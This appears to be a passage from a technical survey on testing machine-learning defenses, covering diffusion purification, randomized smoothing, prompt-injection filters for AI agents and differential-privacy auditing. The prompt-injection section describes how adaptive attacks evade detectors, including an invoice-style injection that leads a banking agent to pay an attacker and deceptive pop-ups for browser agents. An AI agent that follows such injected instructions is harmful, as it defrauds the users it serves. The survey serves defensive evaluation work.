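DiffPure adds fresh noise each time it runs, so the same image can get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next. If an attacked image gets the wrong label in 10% of runs, a single test run will probably give the right label, and the image will count as safe. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, but a majority vote over ten runs would almost never be wrong.

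Single runs also give unstable results. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times, and robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. When they combined 50 runs for each image, the range narrowed to 55.00% to 58.33%.

Kassis and colleagues argue that a single run also understates the danger, because spammers and phishers can resubmit an image as often as they like. DiffPure protected only 17.19% of images when one failure in ten runs counted as a break, and 39.45% when a majority vote over ten runs decided the result. They recommend deploying the majority vote, which also raises accuracy on clean images but multiplies the computation required by an already slow defense.

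The 17.19% figure probably exaggerates the danger of ten submissions. The attack applied the any-of-ten rule at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first failure, so an image could have up to 1,000 chances to fail. Even if the attack never raised an image's failure rate above 1%, the image would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 tries, while ten fresh submissions would succeed only about 10% of the time. Du and colleagues criticize this way of counting and show its effect on an earlier attack, DiffAttack, whose developers had reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues regenerated the attacked images and reran each one 50 times, accuracy was 61.57%. Testers can avoid this problem by saving the final images and testing them again with new noise, using as many runs as a real attacker could get.

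The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. All rows except the last use r = 8. The last three use a larger classifier.

| Test | Attack and gradients | How runs count | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate | One run | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with BPDA | 50 runs combined | 86.08% |
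| Du and colleagues | APGD, exact | 50 runs combined | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact | Any failure in 10 | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency, exact | Majority of 128 | 3.13% |

The low-frequency attack changes neighboring pixels together, which makes the change harder for random noise to cover up. It limits a measure of how different two pictures look to people, instead of using an ℓ∞ budget. The result therefore undercuts the broader claim that DiffPure protects against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't refute DiffPure's claim about changes within r = 8.

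### Why purification helps at all

DiffPure still keeps around 40% accuracy where an undefended classifier would keep almost none, but it may do this mainly by making the best direction of attack unpredictable rather than by cleaning the image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that diffusion purifiers showed little ability to remove the attacker's changes when the attacker knew the random noise in advance. The original DiffPure tests fit this explanation. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a much less random version, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

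Researchers still test new purifiers with weak attacks. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses BPDA for its white-box tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also uses BPDA, because better gradients would take too much computation, and runs 20 attack steps with eight random draws per step. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training, although it cites evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

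*TARO* (2026) does include the low-frequency attack, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. Its new purifier held up much better, under direct attack and against images prepared on that version of DiffPure. Papers also still use old figures as baselines. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) compares its randomized classifier's 76.63% with 71.29% for DiffPure, the original result with a larger classifier.

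### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on noise, but its robustness can be proved. The idea grew out of differential privacy. In 2019, Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues treated an image like a database and the attacker's alteration like a change to one record. If noise limits how much each label's probability can change, a label with a large enough lead must remain the most probable. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter soon proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

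Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "stop sign" and "other". The smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of an image by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, then returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label "stop sign". The attacker may shift the image by an ℓ2 distance of s in any direction.

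For a given p, the attacker does best if the classifier answers "stop sign" exactly when the noise along the direction of the shift stays below some threshold. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from statistics, proves that no other arrangement is worse for the defender.) Noise along any single direction has standard deviation σ, so the threshold is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The attacker's shift moves every noisy copy s closer to the threshold, which lowers the probability of "stop sign" to

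Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ )

This stays above one half, so "stop sign" keeps winning, as long as s is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. No change shorter than R can alter the result of the vote. The proof holds for any classifier, so f can include a diffusion model that removes the noise. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p.

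### What testers can still check

The formula needs a lower bound on p, and developers can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 copies in a larger sample got the same label, R would be about 1.9. At this confidence level, up to about one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong, so a report should state the confidence level and the number of copies.

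The system abstains when the lower bound on p is one half or less. A developer could make wrong answers rare by having the system abstain often, so testers should report certified accuracy, the share of all test images that get a correct label and a certified radius of at least the stated size. An attacker may also be able to cause abstentions without breaking the guarantee, because the winning label's lead can become too small for the sample to confirm near the edge of the certified radius.

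The program may also differ from the theorem. A programmer might apply σ = 0.5 to pixels that run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, choose the winning label and estimate p from the same copies, or reuse fixed noise that an attacker could learn. A company might certify the vote but then classify only a single noisy copy to save money. Testers can look for such mistakes by using EOT to attack the deployed system inside its certified radius. If they change the vote more often than sampling error allows, something is wrong. Talluri notes that a benchmark for formal verification tools for neural networks revealed bugs in three established ones, so software still needs testing even when it has a proof.

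Finally, a certificate covers only the changes its theorem describes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length √3 (about 1.73), which is outside a radius of 1.16. The standard ℓ∞ budget of r = 8 on a CIFAR-10 photo allows changes of length up to 1.74, so that radius doesn't cover all of them either. Kassis and colleagues point out that some changes too subtle for people to notice exceed certified radii, and that certification can take thousands of noisy copies per image.

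## Filtering and rewriting text before it reaches the model

Developers can clean text without retraining the model, just as they can with images. They usually do this for AI agents that read emails, bills and web pages from strangers. Software checks or changes each tool output (the text returned by a tool such as email search) before the agent reads it. The four main methods each rely on a different assumption about attacks.

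### Four operations and their assumptions

Detection means blocking text that looks like an attack. A simple version blocks text with high perplexity, which is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, while the random-looking suffixes that GCG produces have high perplexity. A perplexity filter therefore assumes that attacks look like gibberish, and it can't stop one in fluent English. Trained classifiers, such as PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard, learn from examples of attacks and harmless text. They assume that new attacks will resemble old ones, and that the text alone gives an attack away.

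Rewriting changes the text before passing it on. Paraphrasing assumes that an attack depends on its exact wording, which is true of a GCG suffix but not of a plain request that a good paraphrase would preserve. Other methods remove embedded instructions, which assumes that software can tell instructions from information. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes anything in a tool output that addresses an AI system, whether or not it is malicious. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) scores how well sentences fit the user's request and drops those that don't fit, along with related sentences. *VIGIL* (2026) turns commands in tool descriptions into neutral statements of what the tool does.

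SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, applies the idea behind randomized smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether to comply and returns an answer that matches the vote. The defense assumes that typos break attacks. If an attack has an independent 20% chance of working on each altered copy, it succeeds on a majority of ten copies only about 0.6% of the time. But a plain-English attack with a 90% chance per copy succeeds on a majority about 99.8% of the time, so the vote makes it more reliable.

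Marking doesn't change the untrusted text, only the prompt around it. Spotlighting puts delimiters around each tool output and tells the agent never to follow instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both assume that the model will follow the developer's instructions over the attacker's, even if it was never trained to treat marked text differently.

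### Getting past the filter and still working

An attacker who faces a filter has two objectives: the text has to pass the filter, and it still has to work on the model behind it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) puts this formally. Given ordinary data x and an injected request p, the attacker looks for a connecting text z such that

D(x + z + p) = 0 and f(x + z + p) = the attacker's chosen answer

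where D is the detector, which outputs 0 for clean text, f is the model, and + joins texts end to end.

An attack program can combine the two objectives into one score, as *The Attacker Moves Second* did against Data Sentinel. This defense tells a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel classifies the text as an attack. The attack program gave high scores to texts that made the protected model do the attacker's task while the checking model still repeated the key. With these texts, the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defense.

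Evading the filter can also conflict with getting the agent to act. When *AutoDojo* gave its attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker had started writing texts that passed the filter but no longer got the agent to act.

### Attacks that read like business text

Many attackers get past the filter and still influence the agent by writing text that fits the document. In one of *AutoDojo*'s test cases, a user asks a banking agent to pay December's bill, and the attacker controls part of the bill's text. The benchmark's fixed injection is a message telling the AI assistant to make a transfer first. PIGuard removes nearly all of it, and the attack fails. The adapted version is a short invoice with a tiny verification fee, a payee account and a notice that the payment details have changed. PIGuard lets all of it through,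 and the agent pays the attacker.

Real invoices contain all these elements. This one is an attack because the account belongs to the wrong person, which nobody could tell from the invoice alone. A filter that removed payment details from every invoice would stop the attack, but then the agent couldn't pay any invoices. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses a narrower rule that removes any claim in the data that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account. This rule would also remove a genuine notice from a supplier that had changed banks.

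Attacks succeed more often when users leave more decisions to the agent. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attack success rate was 17.3% when the user's request specified the action and all its details. It was 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document called for, such as the tasks on a to-do list, though this figure comes from only 24 cases.

Removing suspicious characters can also damage legitimate content. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that imitate the characters separating data fields. To stop them, a sanitizer has to strip many characters, including ones in the web addresses and file paths that ordinary tasks need. In the paper's tests, this lowered the ASR but made the system much less useful.

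### Results against adaptive attacks

The table shows results from *The Attacker Moves Second* on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries per case. When the defense was a detector, the attacker also saw its verdict and confidence score. The last column covers ordinary tasks without an attack.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
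|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |

The search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against both Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on three of the four models tested. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was largest for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, where the attack success rate rose from 1% to 99%. But the fixed attack had succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without Spotlighting, so the 1% was mostly due to the model's training. Spotlighting does seem to have helped on GPT-5 Mini, though the team expects that a larger budget would defeat it there too. Human contestants found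 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

PIGuard was the strongest of the four detectors, with attack success rates of 49% to 71% across the models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46, which is still few for an automated attacker. PIGuard and the Protect AI detector also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by nearly half. Prompt Guard let the agent complete almost as many tasks as it did without a detector, but stopped very few attacks. These results fit with those in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* by Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), who tested eight defenses and bypassed each one more than half of the time.

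### Two different results for PIGuard

Against PIGuard, *AutoDojo* raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, while *The Attacker Moves Second* reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* could make up to 800 queries per case and saw both the agent's responses and PIGuard's scores. *AutoDojo*'s attacker made only six revisions and learned only how many times each text had worked. It also had to find one text that worked for many different user requests, because a real attacker often plants a text without knowing who will read it.

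AutoDojo's further tests suggest that none of these limits alone explains the gap. Doubling the number of revisions to 12 raised the ASR only to 30.8%. Telling the attacker which user requests each text had worked on raised the ASR for travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%, but adding PIGuard's scores weakened the attack. The studies also used different models and tasks, which can change the ASR a lot. For example, AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard was 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 28% is best read as the ASR that an attack with limited resources and little information can achieve on a fairly weak model.

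### Newer sanitizers

Several newer methods for sanitizing tool outputs did very well in their developers' own tests. Das and colleagues report that CommandSans cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% without making the agent less useful, and Datta and colleagues report an attack success rate near zero.

Some developers have also tested their own defenses against adaptive attacks. *PISanitizer* (2025) prompts a language model to follow any instructions in a text, then removes the passages that draw unusual attention inside the model. To evade it, an attacker needs an instruction that the model ignores during this check but follows afterward. PISanitizer withstood its developers' attempts to write or optimize such instructions. *PromptArmor* (2025), which uses a language model as a filter, resisted an automated attack called AgentVigil.

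AutoDojo's results are a reason not to rely too much on the AgentVigil test. AutoDojo tested its own attack, AgentVigil and three other earlier attacks against DataFilter, a language model trained to remove injected instructions. All five attacks had the same small budget. AutoDojo's succeeded 33.4% of the time, while none of the earlier ones succeeded more than 5.7% of the time.

### Visual prompt injection

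Agents that operate a web browser often work from screenshots, so attackers can put their text in a pop-up or an advertisement. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups that ask the agent to sign in, pass a security check or allow notifications. The button leads to a malicious page or file whose address isn't visible in the screenshot. As with the fake invoice, a detector given only the screenshot lacks the information that distinguishes the attack from an ordinary pop-up.

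The attacker knew how each defense worked and could test up to ten versions of a page. The agent did what the attacker wanted, such as entering a password or downloading a file, about 92% of the time on average. It is hard to tell from this average how much adapting helped, because the fixed pop-ups already worked 89.3% and 92.0% of the time on the two kinds of undefended agent, and most defenses barely changed those rates.

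The detector SnapGuard shows the effect of adapting more clearly. On agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields, it held the fixed attack to a 15.9% success rate, but the adaptive attack reached 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check of image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. The attacker could evade this check by changing the page's background.

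Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all the fixed attacks, but the share of harmless pop-ups it flagged rose from 1.1% for both kinds of agent to 38.9% for one and 76.7% for the other. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks.

### False alarms

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If 100 out of a million inputs are attacks, the filter catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 harmless inputs, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

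Real filters can do much worse. *PromptShield* (2025) found that Prompt Guard, at its standard setting, caught 22.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.9%. On the same million inputs, it would catch about 23 attacks and raise about 29,000 false alarms.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms on the kind of text that agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in two agent benchmarks, without any attack, and ran fifteen detectors on the outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, including a message confirming a password change. Because most tasks involve several tool outputs, these false alarms would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. When Liu made PIGuard less sensitive, so that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections. PIGuard's relatively good results against adaptive attacks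 therefore probably depend on a setting that blocks many legitimate tasks.

The best detector in Liu's tests, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections at a false positive rate of 1%. At its standard setting, it flagged none of 339 harmless outputs, but with so few outputs, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. Liu used only fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably lower the detection rates.

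High scores on one benchmark may not carry over to another. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark, but it had been trained on examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on agent-style inputs but on none of the benchmarks. Text length also matters. *LongPIBench* (2026) found that many detectors flagged either nearly all long documents or almost none, and that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 95% of the harmless ones, depending on the task.

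Attacks are rare in real browsing data, even among pages flagged as suspicious. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 1.09 million pages that a browser agent had read and that a classifier or a set of keyword rules had flagged. A panel of three models classified only 5.3% of them as containing a real injection.

Using a stronger model as the detector doesn't solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. A small detector trained for the purpose flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the page format, and was more accurate overall than any of the large models. However, its training and test pages came from the same collection, so it may do worse on other data.

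### The case for filters

Filters are cheap and easy to add. The small BrowseSafe++ detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. A separate check can also help because models often follow injections they can recognize. In Chen and colleagues' BrowseSafe++ tests, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

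Filters also stop simple attacks. In AutoDojo, PIGuard stopped every fixed injection on all five models. But newer models already resist most of these attacks. The fixed attack worked 0.3% of the time on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and in BrowseSafe++, injections from real websites worked on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks across seven agents. Adapting those injections over up to 64 attempts raised their success rate to between 31% and 95%. A filter that stops only simple attacks therefore helps weak models most, although even a 1% success rate could be serious for a service that reads millions of pages.

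### Filters compared with limits on actions

*AutoDojo* also tested defenses that limit what the agent is able to do. The table shows its AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | How it works | Tasks completed without attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
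| Protect AI detector | Removes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites text without instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Allows only tool calls that fit a policy based on the user's request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and checks where values come from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

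Progent and ROPE did better than every filter against AutoDojo's attacks, and the agent still completed nearly as many tasks as it did without a defense. Neither defense has to recognize an attack. For example, ROPE can block a payment to an account number that comes from a stranger's invoice, however the invoice is worded.

ROPE comes from the same research group as AutoDojo, which is a reason for some caution. Limits on actions can also be too strict for open-ended work. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% without a defense and 43.3% with ROPE.

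Filters can still be useful alongside such limits. An agent that has read an injection may keep trying to carry it out and neglect the user's task, even if every harmful action fails. *SPILLWAY* therefore restricts the targets of an agent's actions to prevent harm, and removes injected instructions so that the agent can keep working on the user's task.

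## Checking the guarantee of differentially private training

Differentially private training, like randomized smoothing, has a proven guarantee. Testers look for mistakes in the proof or the training code by checking whether attacks on trained models work better than the guarantee allows.

### The definition of differential privacy

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. Training is random, so each dataset can lead to many different models. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

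P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. If δ is 0, adding or removing a record can make an outcome at most 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, 2.7 times when ε = 1 and about 3,000 times when ε = 8. The parameter δ allows small exceptions to this limit and is typically set to something like 10⁻⁵.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether a patient's record goes into the training data. Someone who sees the finished model and knows all the other records can guess the result correctly with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), again ignoring δ. This limit is 73% for ε = 1, 98.2% for ε = 4 and 99.97% for ε = 8. A guarantee with ε = 8 therefore rules out very little, although known attacks are usually much less accurate than it allows.

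### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of records and moves the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, describe a step as follows:

1. Put each record in the batch independently with probability q.
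2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit c, shrink it to length c.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Use the noisy sum to update the parameters.

In symbols, the parameters w become

w − η · ( Σ min(1, c/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ + z )

where the sum runs over the batch, η is the learning rate and z is the noise.

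For example, let c = 1. A mislabeled image's gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An ordinary image's gradient of (0.3, −0.4) stays the same because its length is only 0.5. No record can move the sum by more than 1, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

After each step, a program called a privacy accountant adds the step's cost to a running total. Steinke and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of T steps:

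T · log( 1 + q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) )

This privacy loss is measured under a related definition, Rényi differential privacy, in which the privacy losses of separate steps add up. Privacy accountants convert the total into ε and δ at the end. With 50,000 records, batches of about 500 (q = 0.01), σ = 1 and 2,000 steps, the total is 0.34. At that total, no membership test can be right more than about 65% of the time when half of the candidates are members.

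### From the definition to attacks

The definition also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which a membership test answers that a certain record was in the training data, and let D be the dataset that contains the record. Then P[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's true positive rate, P[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate, and the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This holds for every possible test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a developer claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can have a true positive rate of at most 2.7%. A test that does better refutes the claim. Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound on the real ε:

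ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

The same argument applied to the "no" answers gives a second bound, and testers use the higher of the two.

### Auditing with many training runs

In the most direct audit, the tester trains the model many times and includes a canary in the training data for half of the runs. The canary should be a record that affects the model strongly, such as an image with the wrong label. After each run, the tester measures the model's loss on the canary and guesses that the canary was included if the loss is below a threshold.

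Suppose a tester trains 2,000 models and flags 300 of the 1,000 with the canary and 10 of the 1,000 without it. With δ near zero, the point estimate of ε is ln(0.300 / 0.010), or 3.4. But the 10 false positives could easily have been 5 or 18 by chance. The tester therefore calculates Clopper–Pearson limits, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion, and allows a 2.5% chance of error for each rate. The true positive rate is then at least 27.2% and the false positive rate at most 1.83%, which gives

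ε ≥ ln(0.272 / 0.0183) ≈ 2.7

with 95% confidence. This refutes a claim of ε = 2. It doesn't refute a claim of ε = 3, even though the point estimate is higher than that.

The number of runs also limits how large a lower bound the audit can give. With 1,000 runs of each kind, even a perfect attack, which flags every model with the canary and none of the others, gives a lower bound of only about 5.6, because the real false positive rate could still be 0.37% and the true positive rate 99.63%. The simple formula ignores this uncertainty and gives an infinite ε. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives the same maximum of about 5.6 for audits with 1,000 trials. An audit of this size can't refute a claim of ε = 8, even if the training program adds no noise. Refuting it would take about 11,000 runs of each kind, even with a perfect attack.

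When an audit's lower bound is well below the claimed ε, the model may leak less than the proof allows, or the attack may be weak. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies the simple task of estimating an average from Gaussian data. It shows that an attacker can need on the order of n + n²ρ² reference records to learn what typical data look like, where n is the number of training records and ρ measures the error that the noise adds. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, that is roughly 250,000 reference records, ignoring constant factors. Existing attacks use only about n reference records, and their design prevents them from benefiting from many more, so audits based on them may understate leakage. The theorem doesn't show how large the effect is for neural networks.

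### The refutation of a claimed ε of 0.21

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer instead of the final gradients. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

To find a good canary, Tramèr and colleagues gave wrong labels to 25 test images and trained 1,000 models with each. They chose the image that gave the highest lower bound and added a checkerboard pattern to one corner. They trained another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold. They discarded all of these models before the audit, because the canary and threshold might have looked good on them only by chance.

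For the audit, Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it. The test flagged 4,922 of the models with the canary and 174 of the others. With 174 false positives, the claimed guarantee would allow only about 216 true positives. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. They needed so many models to get a high lower bound. 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claimed ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence, and training them would have taken about eight hours on one GPU.

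The cause was a common programming error. The standard loss is an average over the batch, so the program had already divided each record's gradient by the batch size before clipping it. When it calculated how much noise to add, it divided by the batch size again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar errors. They suggest a quick check that the gradient of a whole batch is no longer than the batch size times the maximum effect claimed for one record. The original program failed this check. Its developers accepted the findings and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

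A failed attack would not have confirmed the guarantee, because differential privacy covers every possible record and this audit tested only one.

### Auditing in one training run

Training a large model thousands of times to test it is impractical, so Steinke and colleagues plant many canaries in a single training run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and gives every canary a score, such as how much training lowered the loss on it. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

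Each guess is like the guess about the patient's record, so with δ = 0 its probability of being right is at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). The canaries share a model and can affect each other's scores, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor can still treat the guesses much like separate coin flips with that probability. The lower bound is the largest ε at which this many correct guesses would have had less than a 5% chance. If 98.2% of 10,000 guesses are correct, the lower bound is 3.87, close to 4, the ε that corresponds to 98.2% accuracy.

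Steinke and colleagues used this method to audit DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries in a dataset of 50,000 records. For models with a guaranteed ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they found lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered the accuracy of the ε = 8 model from 78% to 76%. The researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the lower bounds are slightly optimistic and the real confidence is below the stated 95%.

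The lower bound from a one-run audit can fall well short of the true ε even under ideal conditions. Steinke and colleagues simulated 100,000 canaries with Gaussian noise in their scores, a case where the exact ε can be calculated (4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵). The best audit got 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right. That accuracy corresponds to an ε of about 3.0, and allowing for chance and for δ reduced the lower bound to 2.675. Changing the number of guesses would not have raised the bound, because additional guesses would have been less certain and fewer would have left more room for chance.

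### Why one run finds less

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that an audit with many runs can get as close to the true ε as the auditor likes, given the right pair of datasets and enough runs. A one-run audit often can't. They illustrate the reasons with three algorithms that provide no differential privacy at all:

- **Name and Shame** publishes one record chosen at random. The auditor learns about a single canary and has to guess blindly about all the others.
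- **All or Nothing** usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes the whole dataset. In a single run, the auditor will probably see nothing.
- **XOR** takes a list of ones and zeros and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other entries can work out the last one, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing about any particular entry.

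The problem in the XOR example is interference, which Keinan and colleagues consider the main barrier to auditing DP-SGD in one run. If two canaries are similar photos, training on one also lowers the loss on the other, so the auditor can no longer tell from a low loss which of them was in the training data. Keinan and colleagues propose ways to reduce interference, including an adaptive version of the audit. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats whether each canary was included as a bit sent through a noisy channel, and uses information theory to work out when a one-run audit is feasible. Its method gives higher lower bounds on common private algorithms from far fewer observations.

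Auditors can also design canaries that interfere less with one another. IBIS, which Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) present in *Detectability without Interference*, starts with training records that strongly affect the model's loss on themselves but have little effect on its loss on one another. It then adjusts them so that the model's internal representations of them point in unrelated directions. Earlier methods for one-run audits retrained the model after every adjustment, which could cancel out the computation saved by auditing in one run. IBIS updates a single model as it goes and needs up to 100 times less computation. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, it also detected more leakage than the earlier methods.

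### Seeing every update or only the final model

Steinke and colleagues obtained their lower bounds of 0.7 to 3.5 with white-box access to the whole training process. The auditor saw the model after every update and could insert canaries with any gradient. Each canary's gradient was nonzero at only one parameter, a different one for each canary, so their effects did not overlap. The auditor scored each canary by adding up how far each update had moved the model in the direction of the canary's gradient. Adding more ordinary training data did not weaken this audit.

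An outside auditor can usually only contribute ordinary records and query the finished model. Steinke and colleagues found that ordinary training data made the audit much weaker in this setting. Adding canaries helped only up to a point, probably because the model could not memorize them all.

Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, improved this kind of audit with a better attack. A model does well on some images whether or not it trained on them, so good performance on an easy image is weak evidence of membership. The researchers therefore trained a second network, on images outside the training data, to predict how well the private model would do on each canary without having trained on it, and scored each canary by how far the private model's performance exceeded that prediction. The average lower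 bound, though still very low, rose from 0.208 to 0.253 with 47,500 training images, and from 0.098 to 0.268 with 20,000 training images, all of them canaries.

The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every update, and Steinke and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the proof's bound is tight in that case. When the attacker sees only the final model, audits find less leakage than the bound allows. The real leakage may be lower, or existing attacks may be too weak to find it. Liu and Xiong's results suggest that weak audits explain at least part of the gap. Their one-run audit uses artificial canaries designed to be unrelated to each other, and it evaluates each canary separately instead of ranking it against the others. With access only to the model's outputs, it matched the results of the best audits that use thousands of runs.

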